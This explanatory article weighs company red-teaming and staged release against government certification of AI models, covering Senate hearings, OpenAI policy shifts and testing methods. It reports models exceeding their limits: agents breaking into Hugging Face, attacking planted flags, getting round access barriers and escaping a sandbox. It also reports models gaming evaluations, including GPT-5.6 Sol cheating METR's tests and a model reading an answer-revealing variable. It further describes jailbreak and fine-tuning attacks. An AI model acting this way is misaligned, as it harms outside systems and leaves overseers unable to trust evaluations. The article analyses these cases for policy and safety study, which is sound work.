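# Can company red-teaming and staged release replace government safety certification of AI models?

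## The three practices and the dispute over them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI models, large programs that learn from text, images and other data and then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. Before a company releases a new model, its staff and outside testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The company then usually widens access in steps and fixes faults as users find them. As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires companies to get government approval before releasing a model. Some executives and legislators think that the companies' own practices make such approval unnecessary and that requiring it would be harmful. Their opponents answer that a company selling a product should not be the only judge of that product's safety.

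### The terms

Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully or expose dangerous abilities. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described how OpenAI, the company he heads, red-teamed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving the model, and brought in outside specialists to probe it for false statements, hateful content, disinformation and information about weapons. A separate group, the Alignment Research Center, ran a preliminary evaluation of the model's ability to act autonomously. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for forbidden content after this work. Whether the remaining fraction matters depends on what those requests are for and how many people make them.

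Staged release means giving access to a model in steps, from a few vetted users to the public, with a decision before each step. OpenAI runs its strongest models on its own servers, which lets it watch for misuse, act against offending users and change the safeguards while the models are in use. Iterative deployment is the wider policy of releasing successive models to learn from the use of each and apply the lessons to the next.

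Under government safety certification, a developer may not legally release a model until a public authority, or a body it authorises, has approved it. A licence is similar, but it usually covers the developer or the activity rather than a particular model.

People often confuse certification with weaker arrangements. In voluntary government testing, a public body tests a model with the developer's consent but cannot stop its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the US Commerce Department, has evaluated models this way, according to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In an independent audit, which the law may or may not require, an outside body examines a developer's models or procedures. The auditor may check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, meaning its published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests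 for and which safeguards each level of ability requires. A company with a poor framework can pass such an audit. Disclosure rules require developers to publish documents such as safety frameworks but let them decide whether to release a model.

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Does the law compel it? | Can the examiner refuse the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company red-teaming | The developer and testers it invites | Not by definition | Only the developer can |
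| Disclosure rule | The developer, which must publish | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | An outside body | Sometimes | Not by itself |
| Voluntary government testing | A public body | No | No |
| Compulsory government testing without a veto | A public body | Yes | No |
| Government safety certification | A public authority or a body it authorises | Yes | Yes |

Compulsion and the power to refuse are separate properties, and a politician who calls for "mandatory testing" may want only the former.

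### What a substitute would have to do

Company practice can replace certification only if it performs the five functions that certification would. Senators and witnesses touched on all five at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing of 16 May 2023, whose transcript is *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

1. Finding hazards: discovering what harm a model can do, or what harm people can do with it.
2. Judging whether the residual risk is acceptable. Residual risk is the risk that remains after testing and safeguards, which someone must accept or refuse. Senator Christopher Coons asked Altman how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to deploy.
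3. Being able to stop a release, which takes the power to hold a model back and the will to use it.
4. Giving outsiders reliable information. Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested independent laboratories that would issue scorecards, on the pattern of nutrition labels, and Altman liked the idea.
5. Correcting faults after release, by changing the safeguards, blocking a user or withdrawing the model.

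Red-teaming is mainly a way to find hazards. Staged release is mainly a way to correct faults, though each pause between stages also gives the company a chance to stop. Neither practice settles who should judge the remaining risk. Altman told Coons that OpenAI had spent the months before GPT-4's release looking for harms and also deciding what its standards were going to be, so the company set the standards and judged its own model against them. Certification would give a public authority the power to judge the risk and stop a release, but it would help correct faults after release only if the authority kept monitoring the model.

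### The argument for substitution

The argument turns up in pieces across testimony and speeches. Put in order, it has four premises.

1. Companies know their models best. Their engineers trained the models and work with them daily, while a government office would first have to recruit comparable people. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, a record of which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, published, Senator Ted Cruz mocked the notion that AI engineers need bureaucrats to show them how to build responsibly.
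2. Laboratory tests cannot foresee all uses. Altman conceded in 2023 that OpenAI could not anticipate every beneficial use, abuse or failure, largely because the models try to follow whatever instructions people give them.
3. Gradual use reveals the rest. Altman told Coons that people should meet these systems while they are still weak, so that they can find the limits and work out what rules they need. Building a very powerful system in secret and dropping it on the world all at once would, he thought, go badly.
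4. Prior approval would delay or prevent that learning. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told Cruz that pre-approval requirements would slow innovation. A company waiting for a permit also learns nothing from the users it does not yet have.

If all four hold, certification costs knowledge as well as time, and returns little that the companies did not already know.

The inference is weaker than it looks. Altman affirmed the limits of laboratory testing and the value of gradual use at the same hearing where he asked for a licensing agency, so he evidently did not think they ruled one out. The argument depends mostly on the claim about delay, which in turn depends on how long an approval takes and how often a developer needs a new one. It also depends on the usually unstated premise that a company that discovers a danger will weigh it as the public would.

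Altman gave a reason to believe this in 2025, when he told Senator Brian Schatz that people want products that are generally safe, and that nobody boards an aeroplane expecting to do the safety testing personally. Aeroplanes are an odd example, since governments certify them. His argument has some force for customers, because a chatbot that harms its subscribers is likely to lose them, but much less when the person harmed was never a customer.

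### The argument against it

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman in 2023, told the senators that the large companies' preferred plan came down to "Trust us", and that too much money was at stake for that. He pointed to OpenAI's founding statement, which promised work unconstrained by any need for financial return. Seven years later, he said, the company was largely beholden to Microsoft and caught up in a contest over search engines that had pushed Google's parent company to rush out products. A developer that delays a model loses revenue and perhaps its place to a rival, so its reviewers have a reason to interpret ambiguous safety evidence generously.

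Outsiders bear part of the harm. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) described several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers accessed external systems during testing. A company takes harm to outsiders into account only to the extent that lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity penalize it for that harm. Certification that governs only release would not have protected the victims either, because the incidents happened during testing.

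Learning from use works when mistakes are small enough to survive and repair, but some harms can't be undone. Altman's example of a dangerous ability was a model that can copy itself and escape its developer's control, which a company would not want to discover only after release. Marcus gave a milder example. About a month after GPT-4 appeared, OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, and within weeks other people had built Auto-GPT, a program that could access the internet and write source code. OpenAI had not reviewed it. Marcus wanted an outside agency to ask about such consequences before a release.

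Marcus proposed that developers be required to make a safety case before widespread deployment, arguing that the benefits outweigh the harms. Qualified outside scientists would examine it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a drug. After deployment, an agency would monitor the product and could recall it. Marcus therefore accepted learning from use but objected to leaving the developer in sole charge of it.

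The premise about companies' superior knowledge of their models has also been challenged. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, argued in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. A company may know its model better than any official does and still not know it well, though an agency that examined the same model would have the same difficulty.

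Some people question whether the model is the right thing to regulate. Christina Montgomery of IBM urged the senators in 2023 to write rules for particular high-risk uses, such as elections, and to rely on existing regulators. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this would work for a general tool, since the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud.

### How Altman and OpenAI changed position

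Altman's 2023 proposal combined safety certification with licensing. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should issue licences and be able to take them away, and Altman said yes. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specific rules, Altman named three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Safety standards would include "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". Experts independent of both the company and the agency would carry out audits.

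Altman told Hirono that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. His written testimony also used the softer phrase "licensing or registration". Under registration alone, the government would know that a model exists but could not refuse it.

Two years later Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". He replied, "I think that would be disastrous." In his summary of the hearing, Lima-Strong wrote that Altman had used "disastrous" to describe proposals requiring developers to vet their systems before release. The transcript supports a narrower claim, because Cruz had asked about government approval and Altman's answer covered data, chips, attractive products and premature standards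 without mentioning safety tests. Minutes later Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, and Altman said no. He said that some policy was good but that it could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this as he learned how the world works. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told the senators that OpenAI red-teams "relentlessly"; he did not propose licensing.

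Altman's position changed between the two hearings, and he came close to admitting it in his remark to Schatz. The hearings can be reconciled on paper, since Cruz's adjective invited a hostile answer and the 2023 licence was for future systems. But tests that a model must pass before deployment are prior approval on any ordinary reading, and Altman made no exception for them when he answered Cruz.

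In the summer of 2025, OpenAI warned California's governor in a letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). By August 2026, the company was asking California to add requirements to SB 53, the state's AI transparency law (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI set out its federal plan on 2 June 2026. Once CAISI has the staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation of their abilities, safeguards and resulting risk before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also proposed other duties, including annual independent audits, reports of serious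 incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

Under OpenAI's plan, the government would help to find hazards and inform outsiders, but the developer would still judge the risks and decide whether to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that government testing would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed, because an understaffed evaluator will miss its deadlines. It contrasted the plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. Some observers liked that OpenAI's plan left this decision to the developer, which critics regretted. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, welcomed mostly unclassified testing by a civilian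 agency as the way to keep evaluation from turning into licensing. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that the White House had just given the evaluating role to the National Security Agency in an executive order.

On 9 September 2026, after the incidents with its agents, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, made the case as the company's chief of global affairs: voluntary commitments no longer suffice, and Congress should act before it adjourns. He asked for

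- common requirements for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity protections and greater national preparedness;
- clear rules for reporting incidents;
- shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors.

The rules would apply only to the few well-resourced frontier laboratories. Lehane also wanted developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning the pursuit of a goal in ways that violate human intent, and to notify any organisation whose security a model has breached during development or testing. The notification duty would cover harms that occur before release.

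He did not ask for licensing or prior approval, and he presented the June blueprint, whose evaluator cannot block a release, as the path to a federal law. He went further on one point, writing that governments should establish shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop. He did not say who would decide that a company had fallen short of such a bar, or who could order it to stop. In the same post, he promised that OpenAI would slow or stop when the risk became unacceptable, which leaves the decision with OpenAI for now.

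Congress had not settled the matter by 4 December 2026. AP reported that several bills and drafts were circulating without a clear consensus on what a final law would contain. Altman and five other chief executives had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump in September.

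## How companies red-team a model before release

GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, could listen to speech and answer aloud, so its testers had new capabilities to attack. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the company's own description of how it runs such tests. Staff choose testers to suit the threats, decide which version of the model they will test, give them tools and instructions, and turn the findings into data and new tests.

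### Choosing threats and testers

A red-teaming campaign starts with threat modelling, in which staff consider what could go wrong, who could be harmed and who could cause the harm. They draw on early test results, the abilities they expect the new model to have, past problems with content rules and the model's likely uses. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it gave more weight to disinformation and bias. OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results, and outside testers can then add others.

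OpenAI used more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 over about six months. For GPT-4o, it had used more than 70 by the May announcement and more than 100 by the time it published the system card, the report a company issues with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Those 100-plus testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Headcounts are a poor measure of effort, since a tester may spend an afternoon or a month on the model.

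### Deciding which version they see

The GPT-4o testers worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024. Ten people began on early versions still in development. Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases and the full iPhone app in the last. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access and explain that what a tester can discover depends heavily on the version.

| Version | What testing it can reveal | What it leaves out |
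|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Raw abilities and the risk before any protection | The product's safety; early versions can also understate the final abilities |
| Model with some safeguards | Whether the refusals trained into the model hold | Protections that OpenAI adds later |
| Model with its own and system-level safeguards, before release | Whether refusals and filters work together | Possibly the monitoring and policing of accounts |
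| Released product | Everything that users meet | Any chance to find the fault before users do |

Some faults in a model's safeguards will appear only after release, because only the released product has all of them in place. This supports the case for learning from use, but it doesn't make earlier tests unnecessary, because dangerous abilities are often easiest to see in a model without safeguards.

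### Running the tests

Testers looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions, while those checking a known risk get a specific threat to test and a set way to report results. Testers usually record the prompt, the output, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it.

People with specialist knowledge can judge answers that a general tester could not. For example, scientists examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. Automated attackers can try far more prompts than a person, but they tended to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that failed. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a remedy in which one model brainstorms goals, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car. OpenAI then trains a second model to achieve those goals, rewarding it both for succeeding and for attacking in ways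 unlike its earlier attempts.

OpenAI uses all of these methods together. By 2026 its automated attacker, GPT-Red, was producing attacks both to train new models and to test them. Testing a model against the same attacker used to train it would make the model look more resistant to attack than it is. For one set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI therefore took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

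### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

The GPT-4o testers found that the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. After a red-teaming campaign, staff decide whether an existing policy covers such an example and, if none does, whether to write one. Voice imitation could help fraudsters, and the product was not meant to do it. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, added safeguards, and built an automated test that detects when it uses any other voice, so that the company could check later versions without relying on a person to find the fault again.

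For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 generated many variations on the testers' prompts. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) then checked whether the system refused each forbidden request or adequately rewrote it before generating an image.

Companies also build red-team tests in response to accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on very hard hacking exercises. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test OpenAI built afterwards. In these exercises, a model has to capture a hidden "flag" by breaking into a target. OpenAI picked the hardest ones and planted a second, easier flag in the surrounding test equipment, where a well-behaved model would leave it alone. The preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it captured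 the proper flag in 1.3%. OpenAI warns that a zero on two planted services is limited evidence about other situations. A repeatable test is good at catching the return of a known fault, but OpenAI didn't know about this one until its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of red-teaming. It tests a model as it exists at the time, and companies keep changing models after release. The work is expensive, and reading vile material can harm testers. Newly discovered attacks can leak to people who would use them, and testers with business interests gain from early access. As models improve, judging their answers takes more expertise, so fewer people are qualified to test them while the need for testers grows.

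They add that red-teaming must be paired with "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". This is a striking concession from inside OpenAI, because the company sets its own thresholds.

### From a score to a required safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of dangerous ability, including High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a new, highly dangerous threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

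Nobody can test directly whether a model meets these definitions, so OpenAI uses substitutes. It reasons that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles, so it asks the model questions about experiments that have gone wrong and compares the model's scores with those of human experts. Astra refuses some dangerous questions, which would make it look less able than it is, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct.

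| Test for the High level in biology | Threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virology threshold is roughly what the 80th-percentile expert achieved in a group of 36. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one only because of the adjustment for refusals, and as a precaution OpenAI treated the model as High. OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may no longer distinguish between strong models, and it may drop them.

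The thresholds for the Critical level are less firm. Astra fell short on all four tests. On one, which involves predicting how a small change to a protein alters its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set that threshold using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but calls it preliminary and admits that setting one was difficult. OpenAI had also just replaced two of its three earlier tests for this level. It had a sound reason for replacing one of them, because some versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from a variable whose name included "single_true". Still, OpenAI chose the tests and set the thresholds for its own model.

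The cybersecurity rating had the opposite result. A model is rated Critical if it can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test built from 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them, so it built another test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. It then tested Astra on real software in a laboratory and prohibited experts from giving it ideas.

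Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It developed an attack on the core of an operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security firm, obtained a more moderate result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these findings to justify the lower rating of High. Instead it rated the model Critical, which obliged it to add safeguards and contributed to a restricted launch. This is evidence that a company can apply its own framework against its short-term interest.

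### Safeguards, retesting and the decision

The Critical rating required OpenAI to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra doing damage unprompted. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse some requests, and used classifiers that can block an answer while the model is producing it and reviews that can end in a ban. A monitoring program reads the model's written reasoning and actions to catch unprompted damage, and can pause a conversation. The requirements also applied inside the company, so OpenAI encrypted copies of the model and made it pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it.

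Then the red-teamers returned to attack the safeguards. They replayed old jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its rules forbid, and found no significant regression. Automated searches found some new jailbreaks that drew out help with writing attacks, and OpenAI added defences. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Four private red-teaming organisations also looked for jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer of the defences had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI graded severity partly by how much of the model's skill survived the attack. To qualify, a jailbreak had to extract forbidden help across enough of the policy, so the result does not mean that the organisations found no jailbreaks at all.

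Who writes a test can matter a lot, as Astra's biology results show. On OpenAI's own test of severe requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, used its own list of requests that a model should refuse, and the version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of them. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the questions differ and an answer that SecureBio counted as a failure may carry little risk. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would see no need for further testing.

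OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation, and the leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. They accepted some known faults. In a test where the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Astra tried to get round it in 19% of runs. Releasing Astra anyway may well have been reasonable, because GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 64% of runs and most of the situations were low-stakes, but OpenAI alone made that judgement.

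The public received a summary of the internal report. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into, how the attacks worked, and the details of three bioweapon scenarios it had used to test its safeguards, though it showed the scenarios to selected outsiders. There are good reasons to keep these details secret, but ordinary readers then have to take the most alarming parts of the report on trust, while an official with clearance would not.

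### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tests for many of the same things. In July 2026, it reported how Claude Opus 5 handled single harmful requests, longer conversations and elections, and how often it refused harmless questions. In longer conversations, Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted where the aim was to reduce harm. Anthropic also tested the model with and without the safety instructions it adds on its own website. The model handled harmful requests better with the instructions, so a business that builds on the model without them gets a somewhat less cautious version.

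During external testing of another model, Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and published it. It also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Volunteering this suggests that Anthropic was not trying to conceal problems. As with Astra, though, outsiders helped find the sandbox problem and the developer decided how serious it was.

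### Silver bullet or security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether companies and governments were right to rely on red-teaming as much as they did. They examined six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on early Claude models, and a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference. They also classified 104 research papers.

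The researchers found that people used "red-teaming" for very different activities. Some organisations tested once, while others used each round to choose the targets of the next. Two exercises lasted six or seven months, but crowdsourced testers had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Testers short of time kept returning to the easiest ways of producing harmful output, so harder attacks could go untried. Research also focused more on risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, than on risks nearly everyone would condemn, such as leaking private data. Of the papers reviewed, 69 covered only the first kind and 19 only the second.

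Reporting also varied. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, though one team released all 38,961 of its attacks. No organisation fully reported its costs, and outsiders often could not tell whether a developer had fixed the problems its testers found.

None of the six exercises ended in a decision not to release the model, but the researchers worked from public reports, and a company that quietly abandoned a model would probably not publish one. Their explanation is that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because they have conflicts of interest, while external teams might recommend it but usually lack the power to make it happen.

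In every case Feffer and colleagues examined, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed. They also accepted that companies might do effective work in private. But they objected to treating red-teaming, as publicly defined, as an answer to every risk. They thought this verged on security theatre, a display that reassures people without protecting them. They proposed a list of questions for any exercise, including which version of the model the testers had, what threat they were looking for, what resources they used and who must fix the faults.

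The Astra tests do much better on those questions than the 2023 exercises did. OpenAI specified the threats and usually the model version tested, compared scores with stated thresholds, and published outside findings that were less favorable than its own. It was vaguer about resources, and calls its computing figure a partial accounting.

Common standards have had little influence on how companies red-team their models. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed federal agencies to develop guidelines for red-teaming, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to methods in September 2024. Neither has given companies a shared way to measure safety. OpenAI measures how often a model responds safely to difficult cases modelled on its own users' conversations, and cautions that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable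 with the new ones. Anthropic reports its own rates of harmless responses and compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8. These figures show that each company's new model improves on its last in many respects, but buyers and officials cannot use them to tell which company's model is safer.

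## What testing before release can miss

A model can pass every test and still fail thousands of times once people use it. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 10,000 requests and every answer is safe. If users then send it a billion requests, a failure too rare to appear in the tests can still reach many people.

### Rare failures

Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one request. If the tests are independent and representative of what users will ask, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

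If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to show that.

| Tests, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses | Chance that a one-in-a-million failure would have appeared |
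|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 63% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 95% |

A failure that occurs once in a million uses will probably not appear in 10,000 tests, but it should occur about ten times in 10 million uses. Ten failures might matter if each one gives a user working instructions for a weapon, but they hardly matter if each one is a rude answer.

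A computer can run three million tests, but something has to grade the answers. An automated grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would raise about 300 false alarms. The tests also have to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent tests, because a model that handles one version well will probably handle most of the others.

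Red-teamers deliberately choose the requests most likely to cause trouble, so their tests are not representative of ordinary use, and they usually see a much higher failure rate than ordinary users will. A clean result from skilled attackers can therefore be better evidence than the same number of clean answers to everyday questions. But it is evidence only about the kinds of attack they tried, so the 3/n rule puts no limit on failures from an attack that nobody thought of.

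*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program that searches for harmful outputs can find some that are too rare ever to come up in practice. It can also miss common ones, because it searches the wrong kind of input or settles on a mediocre attack when a better one exists.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to estimate the risk from a large number of requests by testing a small number. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to that exact request, whereas an ordinary test records only whether one answer was harmful. Many requests that a model seems to refuse still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer.

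A rare harmful answer becomes more likely to appear as more people make the same request. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 1,000 tries, a single person who asks will almost certainly get a refusal. If 1,000 people ask, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets the harmful answer.

The forecast uses only the riskiest requests in the test set:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each request in a set of, say, 1,000.
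2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ is the score that only one request in n exceeds.
4. Extend the line to a larger n, such as 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In effect, the researchers measure how much worse the worst request gets as the sample grows from 100 requests to 1,000, and assume the trend continues.

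Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of requests could predict a model's riskiest response in a much larger set. They used requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, the researchers predicted the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a request draws out the harmful information) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000.

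The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low can make a model seem safer than it is. The first method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of its forecasts must have been very far off.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

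This work is useful but falls well short of a guarantee. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 requests, while popular models receive billions. The method also relies on future requests resembling the test requests, but attackers adapt to a model's defences and people invent new uses for it. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test requests from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real requests arrive. This is a good argument for releasing a model in stages.

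### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A model may fail a test of dangerous ability because it lacks the ability or because the testers set the model up badly. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it describes the set-up. The audit cites an observation by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, that models which fail without tools often succeed once testers use better methods.

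Testers can improve the prompt, fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples), or add scaffolding (software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps). Each can raise the score, and nobody knows in advance when to stop. Testing can prove that a model has an ability, but when testers don't find one, they have shown only that they couldn't find it with the time and tools they had.

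Testers should try as hard as a real attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety rules, gave one developer's framework 50% on this point. The framework listed suitable methods but offered no evidence that the company would use them as thoroughly as the attackers it was worried about would.

How a test is scored can matter as much as how it is set up. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and published its results in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

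The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in an intermediate submission to get information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts.

| How METR counted a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
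|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimate grew about 24-fold with no change in what the model did. Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it never did. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

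METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and test scores supplied by OpenAI suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is plausible, but it relied partly on the developer's own evidence when the independent measurement was unreliable.

*When Your Model Games Its Own Tests* (2026), a post on a personal website about coding agents, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also caught every frontier model it tested trying to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations. This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than METR's first-hand one.

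### Changes after the test

Testers examine a model with particular tools and instructions, but other people later change both, as happened early on with Auto-GPT. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, says that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that scaffolding (added tools and instructions) could bring out dangerous abilities, including deception and hacking.

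Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. In experiments the essay describes, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, for as little as $200, made a model comply with requests it had previously refused. The essay is undated and the experiments used earlier models, so the price may not hold today. The risk is greatest when a developer publishes the model's weights, because the developer then can't see or reverse what others do to the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse fine-tuning requests, but it can't foresee every tool a customer will connect.

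Sometimes the developer itself changes a model after release, as OpenAI did with the 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users. Someone then has to decide how large a change must be to require a new test.

Even an unchanged model can behave differently over a long conversation. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single questions and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a request at first, then give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context. Testers can simulate such conversations, but each extra turn multiplies the number of possible conversations they would need to test.

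### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make the model behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it treats a simulation as a game without consequences. In both cases, the test results become a less reliable guide to how the model will behave after release.

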